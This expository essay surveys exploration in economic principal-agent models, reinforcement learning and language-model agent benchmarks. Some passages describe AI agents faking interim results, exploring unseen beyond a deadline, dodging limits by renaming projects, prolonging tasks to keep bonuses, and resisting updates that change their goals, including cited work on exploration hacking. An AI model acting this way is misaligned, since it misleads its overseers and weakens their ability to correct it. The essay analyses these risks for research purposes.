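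A regulator that ran the trial itself would approve the drug when the evidence rose to one fixed level and reject it when the evidence fell to another. When the company runs the trial and can quit, a fixed approval standard is no longer best. After poor results, the company may quit because approval looks too unlikely, even though the regulator would still value more data. The regulator can then lower the standard slightly, and both sides gain from continuing the trial as long as the new standard is still strict enough for approval to be worthwhile.

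McClellan proves that the best standard stays fixed until the evidence falls to the point where the company would quit. From then on, the regulator lowers the standard each time the evidence reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the company from quitting. It never raises the standard, and it rejects the drug if the evidence falls far enough. A bad drug is therefore more likely to win approval after a long trial than after a short one. For example, if the standard falls from 95% confidence to 90%, the share of bad drugs among those approved at that standard doubles from 5% to 10%.

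The company may also know something about the drug before the trial starts. The regulator can then offer a fast track to companies that say they are confident. The fast track starts with a lower standard, but the standard jumps if the evidence falls below a certain level. The offer is less attractive to a company that has exaggerated its confidence, because it expects to reach that level more often. This lets the regulator test a company's private information without requiring any payment.

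### When the agent is paid and can shirk

With payments, a principal can change what the agent wants. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study an agent that doesn't care about success and has to pay c for each period of effort. If the project is good, a period of effort succeeds with probability λ, which depends on the agent's ability. A success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. With β as the current probability that the project is good, effort is worthwhile while βλ ≥ c. Starting from a probability β₀, the efficient number of periods is

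$$1+\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{c}{\lambda-c}\cdot\dfrac{1-\beta_0}{\beta_0}\right)}{\log(1-\lambda)}$$

rounded down. More able agents don't always work for longer. If the project has an even chance of being good and c is 0.05, an agent with a success rate of 0.12 should try for three periods, one with a rate of 0.2 for five and one with a rate of 0.5 for four. The most able agent would probably have succeeded early on if the project were good, so its failures are stronger evidence that the project is bad.

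If only the agent's effort is hidden, the principal can sell the agent the project for an upfront fee and let it keep the full value of a success. The agent then chooses the efficient amount of exploration. If only the agent's ability is hidden, the principal can pay c for each period worked and let each type of agent work for the efficient length of time. In both cases the principal keeps the whole surplus.

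When effort and ability are both hidden, Halac and colleagues find that the more able type still works for the efficient length of time, but the less able type usually stops too early. An able agent could accept the contract meant for a less able one and profit from its higher success rate. To prevent this, the principal has to leave the able agent some of the surplus, and shortening the less able type's contract reduces that amount. The combination can therefore produce too little exploration even when nobody likes or dislikes exploring, apart from the effort it takes. A larger share of able agents can even lower the average success rate, because it gives the principal more reason to shorten the less able type's contract.

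### What changes with an AI agent

Guo considers only rules without payments, which suits software well because a company can limit an AI agent's running time more easily than it can pay the agent a bonus. Several of Guo's other assumptions fit software less well.

The most important assumption in Guo's model is that the company can see both exploration and success. Time spent on the new product is clearly exploration in the model, but an agent that runs its tests during routine work, as the website agent can, could explore well beyond the deadline without the company noticing. The agent could also report "promising intermediate results", which are easier to fake than a customer's order, so the company should extend the deadline only for results that it measures itself. The company needs a different kind of rule if it can't see the agent's search, only the final proposal.

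Guo also assumes that the company knows which way the agent is biased. This is often a reasonable assumption for a research team. But an AI agent trained with a bonus for novelty may explore too much, while one trained to finish each task quickly may explore too little, and the company may not know which effect is stronger. Suppose the company sets the 3.5-month deadline for an agent whose ratio is a third of the company's. The deadline has no effect on agents with priors below 0.9. It stops the others at 3.5 months, although the company would want them to explore for at least 4.6 months. This mistake reduces the company's gain by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the deadline doesn't fix the larger problem that the agent gives up too early. Even without a deadline, the company gains 36.8% from this agent, compared with 39.5% if it knew θ and controlled the stopping date.

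A company that is unsure whether the agent wants more or less exploration than the company does could set both a minimum and a maximum exploration time. If the two are equal, exploration ends at 2.4 months, a date that depends only on the company's own ratio and the average prior. The company still earns 35.8% this way without knowing the agent's preferences, provided that it can force the agent to continue as well as to stop.

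To set the best deadline, the company also needs to estimate the agent's ratio, though errors in that estimate matter less than one might expect. If the company set the deadline for a ratio of 3 and the true ratio was 10, it would gain 35.9%, still slightly more than with the single date. An agent that believes the odds of success are twice their true value stops at the same time as a well-calibrated agent with twice the ratio, so the company can't tell from stopping dates alone whether an agent is overconfident or has different goals.

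The company also needs to know how priors are distributed, and its experience with one AI model may not apply to the next. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal that has no reliable idea of which circumstances will arise. The principal chooses at random which set of actions to allow, and the agent then picks from that set. The right randomisation minimises the principal's worst-case expected loss relative to what it could achieve if it knew everything the agent knows. The model covers a single decision, so applying it to exploration would mean treating the stopping date as one choice.

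Guo's deadline covers one risky task. An AI agent with many possible projects could abandon one at the deadline and start a very similar one under another name, with a fresh allowance. To prevent this, the company would have to decide which projects count as the same, or cap total exploration across all projects.

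## Exploring for the wrong reward

A deadline like Guo's limits how long an agent explores, but not what it tries to find out. An agent can stay within its budget and still use all of it to learn things useless to its principal. A designer can cause this by adding a bonus for the wrong kind of information. It can also happen when the designer's reward is correct, if training leaves the agent with a different goal.

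### The noisy television

Designers usually add exploration bonuses when the real reward is rare. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that moves at random may never get there, and then it has nothing to learn from. One popular bonus depends on the agent's own prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and each step earns

$$r_t = -\log p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{current observation, action})$$

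The bonus is large when the model assigned a low probability to what happened. As a place becomes familiar, the model predicts it better and the bonus shrinks, so the agent moves on.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this kind of bonus alone in 54 simulated environments. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In a maze with nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never got there. With the bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

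The researchers then put a television in the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. If the television has 16 equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each one a probability of 1/16, so every change of channel earns a bonus of log 16, or about 2.8, however long the agent has been watching. A new room earns a bonus only until the agent knows what is in it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such bonuses don't distinguish ignorance, which more data can reduce, from randomness, which it can't.

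*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the bonus and the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, along with the first remedy, which was to reward prediction errors that shrink over time. Hou, An and Du developed a modern version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). Their bonus is the model's expected error before its latest update minus its current error, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Static on a screen never becomes more predictable, so the agent earns roughly nothing for watching it.

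They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version they added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited:

| What the bonus rewards | Cells visited without the noise control | Cells visited with it |
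|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, for features the agent can influence | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Improvement in predictions | 77% | 67% |

Rewarding improvement lost the least performance when noise was added, but it did much worse than the other two methods without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version could be luck, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs. Hou and colleagues still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

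Rewarding improvement also doesn't stop the agent from learning irrelevant things. A television that showed an endless series of documentaries would keep improving the agent's predictions without helping it find the exit. A designer has to consider what the agent could do with information to tell whether it is useful.

### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues treat the whole learning process as one long decision problem. Its state consists of the physical situation s and the history h of everything the agent has observed. A learning algorithm is a strategy that picks an action for every combination of the two. The best algorithm earns the most reward on average over the worlds the agent might be in, including the reward it earns while still learning.

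Let V\*(s, h) be the expected future reward of the best algorithm in situation s with history h, and let h₀ be the history at the start, when the agent has learned nothing. Then

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth to a newcomer. The value of information is how much the agent's experience changes its prospects from that position.

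Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat 21 units of food per round. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush takes a round and uses 5 units. There is a 10% chance that the bush provides 150 units per round, and otherwise it provides nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05, or 420. Checking the bush first is worth

$$-5+0.95\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{0.05}+0.9\left(0-5\cdot 0.95+0.95^2\cdot 420\right)\right]\approx 600$$

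The last part covers the likely case in which the caterpillar takes one bite, finds no food and walks back. Even so, the caterpillar should check the bush unless its discount factor is below about 0.82, in which case it should stay on the weed.

Many common learning algorithms would stay on the weed even with a discount factor of 0.95. They choose the fixed plan that looks best on current beliefs, as if they would never revise it. On those beliefs, moving to the bush for good is worth only 280, which is less than staying on the weed. If such an algorithm were at the bush, it would value a first bite at 389 (the paper prints 369, but its formula gives 389). The true value is 637, which includes the gain from staying if there is food. A bonus for trying new places can correct this kind of error.

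Information can have a negative value under this definition. A caterpillar that learns the bush is empty can expect 420 on the weed, down from 600 before it knew, so the news is worth −180. News of a full bush is worth 2,245. On average the news is worth 62.5, which is positive, as Good's theorem requires. A bonus equal to the value of information would therefore penalise the agent for most of its trips to the bush.

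Real bonuses use rougher signals, such as the number of visits to a place or the size of a prediction error, and they mislead the agent when the signal doesn't match the value. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a penalty for surprise, the opposite of curiosity. It could make a driverless taxi safer by keeping it away from erratic drivers. But if the penalty also applied to the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi would take needless detours around the square.

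### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses cannot change which strategy is best. They have the form

$$F = \gamma\,\varphi(h') - \varphi(h)$$

where h is the history before a step, h′ is the history after it and γ is the discount factor. The function φ, called the *potential*, can be any bounded score of how promising the agent's situation and knowledge are. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a lifetime, each step's φ(h′) cancels against the next step's φ(h), and only −φ(h₀) remains. Every strategy receives that same total, so the bonus leaves their ranking unchanged.

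Suppose φ is the number of rooms the agent has discovered and γ is 0.95. Finding a new room raises the bonus by 0.95 immediately and lowers it by 0.05 in every later step. Those later deductions have a present value of exactly 0.95, so they cancel the initial increase. The bonus still helps because an inexperienced learner responds to the increase before it has learned to expect the deductions.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a version of this result for potentials that depend only on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues extend it to the full history, which lets a designer reward knowledge as well as position. They also prove that no other form is safe in every problem. If a bonus differs from this form by Δ at some step, they can construct a problem in which one action earns Δ/2 more real reward than another, but the bonus makes the agent prefer the worse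 action.

The theorem applies to an agent that counts reward over its whole learning lifetime, as in meta-reinforcement learning. An ordinary algorithm scores a policy on a single episode, so a policy that discovers a room near the end of an episode avoids most of the repayments. For this setting, Lidayan and colleagues also require that φ have an upper limit and never fall, so it must eventually level off. Once φ can rise by no more than a small ε, the bonus can't make a policy look better by more than ε, so the policy the algorithm settles on is within ε of the best. The number of rooms discovered meets both conditions if the maze is finite. The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and it assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, the designer has to add the remaining bonuses at its last step.

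Prediction error fails the second condition because it rises in front of the television and falls when the agent turns away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current place is to a model that stays fixed during the episode. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of test cases. They tested this in a row of eight positions, with a television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough ordinary curiosity bonus, the agent reliably ended up watching television. With the converted bonus, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, and kept collecting it.

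*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another kind of conversion, which in effect subtracts the whole accumulated bonus at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this treats what the agent learned as worthless once the episode ends, although the agent can still use it in the next one.

Designers often use bonuses without any such correction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard bonuses for curiosity, novelty and rarely visited states can all change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about its own reward functions, which a language model wrote. It also warns that a bonus given at every step can encourage an agent to prolong its task.

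### A bandit and a car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first theorem on a bandit with two arms, one that pays 90% of the time and one that pays 10%. The agent gets ten pulls and doesn't know which arm is which. A training algorithm improves the agent's strategy over many such bandits. Without a bonus, the agent switched arms too much at first and slowly learned to switch less.

The researchers then rewarded the agent for pulling the first arm that had paid out. When they used the number of these pulls as a potential, the agent reached low regret faster in training and still found the best strategy. When they added the number directly to the reward, the agent learned to stay with the first winning arm whatever happened next, and it never reached the lowest regret.

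An agent that makes this mistake, switching after every failure until its first success and then never again, has an average regret of about 0.90 over the ten pulls, compared with about 0.62 for the best strategy and 4 for choosing at random. The problem is a narrow test of exploration, though. Exactly one arm is good and pulling either arm is equally informative, so the agent never has to give up expected reward to learn. The experiment therefore shows that a badly built bonus can distort a strategy, but not that a well-built one can teach an agent to give up reward when the information is worth it.

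A second experiment did require a search, because only one of the agent's 100 levers gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour made it alternate for ever between the right lever and useless ones.

In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. The car has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed, so researchers added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley. The bonus was four times the distance, so at any distance above 0.25 it was larger than the point lost per step. The agent climbed higher early in training but then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses.

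Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost its bonus every time it rolled back. The greatest distance so far worked better as a potential, since it never falls. On average over ten runs, the agent explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner with this bonus than without one. It also did not learn to avoid the flag.

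### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems preserve the best strategy for whatever reward the designer started with, even if that reward is the wrong one. Suppose the company with two sign-up pages really wants customers who stay. Page A signs up 10% of visitors and keeps 80% of them, while page B signs up 12% and keeps 50%. Page A is better for the company because 8% of its visitors become customers who stay, compared with 6% for page B. But if the agent's reward is the number of sign-ups, its best strategy is to show page B, and a bonus in the safe form may help it discover this sooner.

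The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent will find the best strategy or avoid damage while it learns. A potential that favours untried actions could lead a robot to try a staircase and fall.

Within those limits, the company could let the agent choose the potential, and so decide which discoveries to seek first, as long as the company's own code calculates the bonus. If the agent replaces one potential with another, the next bonus has to subtract the old potential so that the terms still cancel. In the lifetime version of the problem, the agent's choice then can't change which strategy earns the most. It can still change how much reward the agent loses along the way, so the company would need a separate limit on that.

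### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that until then had led to the same behaviour. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

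*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced a broader version of the concern, that training may produce a model which itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective may differ from the one used in training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has applied the idea to exploration. Hubinger's argument has three premises:

1. Training can give an agent a goal that differs from the reward its designer used.
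2. An agent with a goal explores when it expects the results to help it achieve that goal.
3. Finding out that the designer intended another goal would not help it achieve the one it has.

If all three are true, an agent that directs its own exploration gets better at pursuing its goal without ever testing whether the goal is right. Hubinger calls learning to pursue a goal better *capability exploration* and learning whether the goal is right *objective exploration*.

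Hubinger's example is an agent that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The designer wants it to reach the exit, but it may have learned to reach the arrow. The designer then puts it in a larger maze and moves the arrow away from the exit. If the agent gets lost, the failure is obvious and fairly harmless. Hubinger worries more about an agent that explores the larger maze skilfully and goes straight to the arrow. Its exploration helps it find the arrow, but it has no reason to visit the exit as well and compare the rewards.

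### How well the premises hold up

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least in simple games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, placing it off the dish in about 1% of the mazes was enough to keep the mouse from learning to go to the dish instead.

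They also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to prevent the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can't rule it out. This shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that training will favour it.

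Hubinger's first premise doesn't require the agent to represent its goal explicitly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out in discussion with Hubinger that an agent with only a collection of learned habits can also act competently in new situations while producing the wrong outcome.

The second premise is true by definition for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it is less certain for a trained network. The robot chef may open every cabinet out of habit, even when it no longer needs anything. Such an agent could accidentally find evidence it would not have looked for. The mouse experiments don't test this premise, because the mouse sees the whole maze from the start and has nothing to explore.

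The third premise holds if the agent is certain of its goal, because information that can't change a decision has no value. An agent whose only goal is to reach arrows would go to the arrow whatever it learned about the designer's wishes, so that knowledge is worth nothing to the agent, though it may be worth a lot to the designer. One exception is an agent that expects its designer to switch it off for going to the wrong place, but it would learn the designer's wishes to avoid being switched off, and its goal would stay the same.

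The argument is about what the agent seeks, but a designer can still learn a lot by watching it. If the agent walks past the exit to reach the arrow, anyone tracking its path can see that its goal is the arrow.

### Can the designer do the exploring?

Shah first replies that the designer's algorithm normally controls exploration across episodes, and the agent's goal does not influence that algorithm. If the algorithm's random actions sometimes take the agent to the exit, and reaching it earns a reward, training can correct the goal.

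This works only if the designer varies the training mazes as well as the actions, so that the arrow is sometimes away from the exit. If the arrow always marks the exit, every route to one is a route to the other, and the agent can't learn which of them matters however much it moves at random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an algorithm can do much of this. It searches for mazes in which the mouse does much worse than it could and trains more on those, instead of drawing mazes at random. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those mazes come up more often. In the corner task, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which used the best possible score for each maze, worked in all three of their tasks even when only 1 maze in 100,000 distinguished the two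 goals.

The method is less reliable when the algorithm has to estimate the best possible score. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version that estimated this score performed worse than ordinary training. The method can also fail if none of the original mazes separates the goals and the algorithm can't edit mazes to create ones that do. It also assumes that the designer's reward is correct in those unusual mazes, where a badly specified reward is most likely to go wrong.

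Hubinger accepts the distinction between exploration within an episode and across episodes, but was thinking mainly of agents that keep learning while in use, like the website agent with its nightly updates. Hubinger suggests that an agent that understood how its choices affect later updates would welcome updates that helped it pursue its current goal and resist those that changed the goal. Shah doubts that standard training would produce this behaviour, because it rewards a policy only for what happens within an episode. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can train language models to influence the outcome of later training through what they explore.

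### Making the agent unsure of its goal

Shah's second reply challenges the third premise. An agent that is properly uncertain about its objective would explore the objective for the same reason it explores anything else, because the information is valuable to it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the designer wants it to reach the arrow and a 10% chance that the designer wants it to reach the exit. Reaching the right place earns a reward of 1 in each maze. The agent can find out which place is right by visiting both in the first maze, but the extra walking reduces its total reward by 0.5. If it always goes to the arrow, it expects 0.9 per maze. If it checks in the first maze, it gets 1 per maze, minus the one-time 0.5, so checking is worthwhile if it will face more than five mazes in total. An agent that is certain the designer wants the arrow would never check, however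 many mazes remained.

This depends on the agent being able to see the reward. If it can't observe which place in the larger maze gives the reward, visiting both is pointless. It could ask the designer instead, and Shah notes that human input can provide information without the losses of exploration.

Hubinger answers that nobody knows how to build such an agent or confirm that they have built one. It is also unclear which goals the agent should consider possible and how likely it should consider each one. Shah acknowledges that the reply assumes well-specified probabilities, but says that ordinary exploration has the same problem, since an agent can't judge what an untried action is worth without some prior beliefs about it.

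The comparison is fair, but a mistake about goals is harder to correct. An agent with poor beliefs about a maze still collects evidence as it walks around. An agent that gives the right goal zero probability has no reason to look for evidence about that goal, and may not treat such evidence as relevant if it finds any. For example, if the designer wanted the agent to take the shortest route, the agent wouldn't learn that by checking whether the arrow or the exit gives reward.

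The maze example also shows why it is hard to verify that an agent is uncertain. An agent that gives the exit a 1% chance should check only if it expects to face more than 50 mazes. In a test that it knows will last 20 mazes, it would behave like an agent that is certain about the arrow. Longer tests would help, but an agent could visit both places out of habit, without being ready to change its goal. A better test is to show the agent that the exit gives the reward and then see whether it goes there in the next maze.

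Until someone can build and verify such an agent, the principal has to do the objective exploration. The company could reserve part of its testing budget for pages where sign-ups are likely to be a poor guide to how many customers stay. It would choose those pages itself and judge the results by retention. An agent that optimizes only for sign-ups has no reason to run these tests, however good it is at testing pages.

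## How well language-model agents judge their own exploration

An agent that shares its principal's goal can still explore badly if it misjudges what a trial is worth, as language models often do. In a typical experiment, researchers describe a task to a model, show it the results so far, let it decide what to try next, and compare its choices with those of a simple rule.

### Sticking with the first choice

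In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a two-armed bandit task, framed as a choice between planets X and Y, where the model might find gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition and saw its full record before every choice.

In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. At the least random settings, the models spent at least 80 of the 100 rounds on a single planet in 90% to 97% of games. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. This lost them nothing because the planets were equally good, but they had explored too little to know that.

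In the other version, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. On the same settings, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds, and in their better conditions they collected 73 or 74 rewards out of an expected maximum of 75. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for rarely re-checking Y, but with a gap this large, re-checking had little benefit. A bigger weakness of the test is that the models nearly always tried the better planet first. An agent that started on Y and switched after 3% of failures would spend an average of about 40 of the 100 rounds there before trying X.

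Developers can make a model's choices more random by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which it draws each word. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched planets after 51% of failures, but also after 32% of successes. It chose the better planet in only 65% of rounds, and its total reward fell from 74 to 50. Most of the loss came from picking the worse planet. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which can explain at most two of the 24 lost rewards. Temperature adds noise regardless of what the agent already knows, whereas UCB favours arms that the agent has rarely tried.

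The models had to answer with a single character, so they could not reason before choosing. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 are also several generations old.

Randomness can still help an agent that is badly stuck. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, on five arms, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. At temperatures of 0.7 or below, the model earned 90 fewer rewards over 500 rounds than it would have by always playing the best arm. Choosing at random would have earned 80 fewer. In 90% of games, the model never played the best arm in the second half. At a temperature of 1.5, the shortfall was only 35, compared with 18 for UCB. But higher temperatures hurt the same model in TextWorld, a text adventure about cooking in which each action is a typed command. Its score fell from 39% at a temperature of 0 to 14% at 1 and 0% at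 1.5, because more and more of its commands were invalid or incoherent.

### When the labels decide

A standard bandit algorithm uses only rewards, but a language model also reads the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter, using three options whose rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

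They compared random strings with three kinds of meaningful label. Rank labels called the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". Descriptive labels named things whose relative value the model could work out from general knowledge, such as clothes for a customer with known tastes in a known climate. Emotive labels were adjectives such as "Phenomenal", "Typical" and "Repulsive". The meaningful labels were either correct or swapped, with the best arm given the worst arm's name. For all but the emotive labels, the table shows regret in the clothing task, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB1, which ignores labels, had a regret of 0.15.

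| Model | Random strings | Rank labels, correct | Rank labels, swapped | Descriptive labels, correct | Descriptive labels, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 when the labels were correct because they went straight to the best arm. With swapped labels, they went straight to the worst arm and mostly stayed there. Fudenberg and He described this failure, in which an agent confident in a wrong theory never runs the trial that would refute it. Swapped emotive labels misled OLMo almost as badly, with a regret of 0.90, but Qwen's regret was only 0.34. Gemini usually tried every arm regardless of the labels, except when the clothing task used descriptive ones.

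When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, the models explored much more, unless they were already trying everything. The subtraction doesn't change which arm is best or by how much. The models seem to have treated a positive reward as a sign that they had chosen well, and a negative one as a sign that something better was available.

Warning agents that the labels might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both changes usually reduced regret when the labels were wrong and raised it when the labels were right. The effects varied widely between models and tasks, and each condition had only ten runs.

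If the company's files call page B "the improved design", its agent may show page B to everyone. Replacing such descriptions with neutral codes would remove that bias, but also remove knowledge that makes a language model useful. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that the models they tested were worse than simple linear regression at using past data to pick the best option. The models did help explore large sets of meaningful options by suggesting which ones to try.

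### Wasted moves

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures to explore from failures to use what the agent already knows. Their agents move around a partly visible grid, looking for tasks that they must complete in the right order. Random codes replace all meaningful names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

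The researchers count a move as an error if no reasonable strategy would produce it, meaning that it brings the agent no closer to any unexplored cell or any task it could complete, or that the agent is going round in circles. If the agent knows of no task it can complete, the move is an exploration error. If only completing a known task would be useful, it is an exploitation error. If both exploring and completing a task would be useful, it counts as both.

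Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error for less than 1%. The task partly guarantees this result, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent must explore to find what it needs to finish. The models also differ in general ability, so the stronger ones may explore better and succeed more often without the better exploration causing the success. The measure counts only wasted moves, so it can't show whether an agent stopped exploring at the right time.

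Models with the same success rate can also explore different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task, but Gemini explored more in the second half of each episode. Opus avoided unexplored cells even when a route through them was no longer than a familiar one. A principal who wanted a map of the grid as well as the finished task would have preferred Gemini.

Giving the agents a running summary of what they had found reduced both kinds of error. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) reports a similar result for agents searching a partly hidden image. Giving Gemini 3.6 Flash a map of the places it had already visited cut its rate of repeat visits from 16% to 6%. Newer models still differ a lot on this test. Claude 5 Fable searched thoroughly with few repeats. On the harder level, GPT-5.6 Terra took 61 moves on average, and 46% of its visits were repeats even with the map.

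### Sixty measurements

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) is the most recent of these tests. It simulates a laboratory that is looking for a good protein variant and can make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Because readings are noisy, the agent can use each measurement either to test a new candidate or to retest an old one. The agent controls what it explores, but the total number of measurements is fixed.

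There are 160,000 candidates, and only 7% work at all. The environment rejects orders for the rest and prompts for a replacement. Karim and Keon compared five models against scripted rules on an artificial problem and on real data for two proteins. The simplest rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The table gives the share of measurements used for re-tests and the true value of the final choice, for the artificial problem and for one protein, GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

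| | Re-tests, artificial | Final choice, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial problem, every model did a little worse than the simple rule, achieving between 75% and 89% of the rule's improvement on the starting candidate, which was worth 6.87. The differences on GB1 were much larger. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, did slightly better than the rule there, though the lead could be luck. The comparison favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after the runs, to suit each problem.

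The first three models in the table re-tested so much because they ran out of new candidates to propose. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in a whole campaign. Even when readings were exact and re-tests gave no new information, these models spent at least half of their measurements on them. Giving the models a running summary of past readings or an explanation of how the problem worked hardly changed this. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing sharply, and on GB1 it raised the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek by more than three units.

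Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial task. It explored about as well as the simple rule but then often chose a candidate with one lucky measurement. It sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round, yet in 78% of campaigns its final choice was based on one measurement.

The agents had no tools, and their only memory was the record in their prompt, so an agent that could fit a statistical model to its readings might do better. The results may also be out of date, since even GPT-6.1 Sol now has a successor.

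### The same agent with a fixed budget and its own

These experiments compare a model with a separate rule. A better test of whether an agent should set its own budget would compare the same agent with and without control of that budget. A few experiments come close to this.

Gurjar and colleagues built a system in which a model that decides to explore lists up to 20 possible actions, drops those it has already tried in the same situation, and picks from the rest at random, with more plausible actions more likely. In one version, a fixed schedule makes the picks less random as the game goes on. In the other, the agent decides at each step whether to explore and how randomly to pick. The table shows their scores in TextWorld, along with the same models playing without the system:

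| Model | Without the system | Fixed schedule | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29 | 6 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41 | 21 | 42 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 62 | 9 | 70 |

The agent's own decisions easily beat the fixed schedule, but the schedule was a weak baseline, since it did worse than no system at all. It concentrates exploration at the start, which suits a bandit, while a player in a text adventure needs to explore whenever it gets stuck. The results in the last two columns also come from a single run each. The prompt told the agent to explore only if it was going in circles or was uncertain, so the designers supplied much of the rule. Gurjar and colleagues suggest automatic loop detection as a future improvement. Comparing the agent with that adaptive rule would be a fairer test of whether its own judgement adds anything.

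When Qwen decided for itself when to explore but picked from its list with equal probabilities, its score fell to 15, so deciding when to explore wasn't enough on its own.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons for reasoning, where the budget is the amount of text a model may write before it acts. This isn't exploration in the full sense, because the model gets no new data from the world, but the trade-off is similar. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, trained a small controller to choose between a short and a long allowance at each step. To produce the training data, they ran a task twice from the same point, once with each allowance, and compared the final results. With the same underlying agent, success rates were:

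| Task | Always short | Always long | Controller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key-value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
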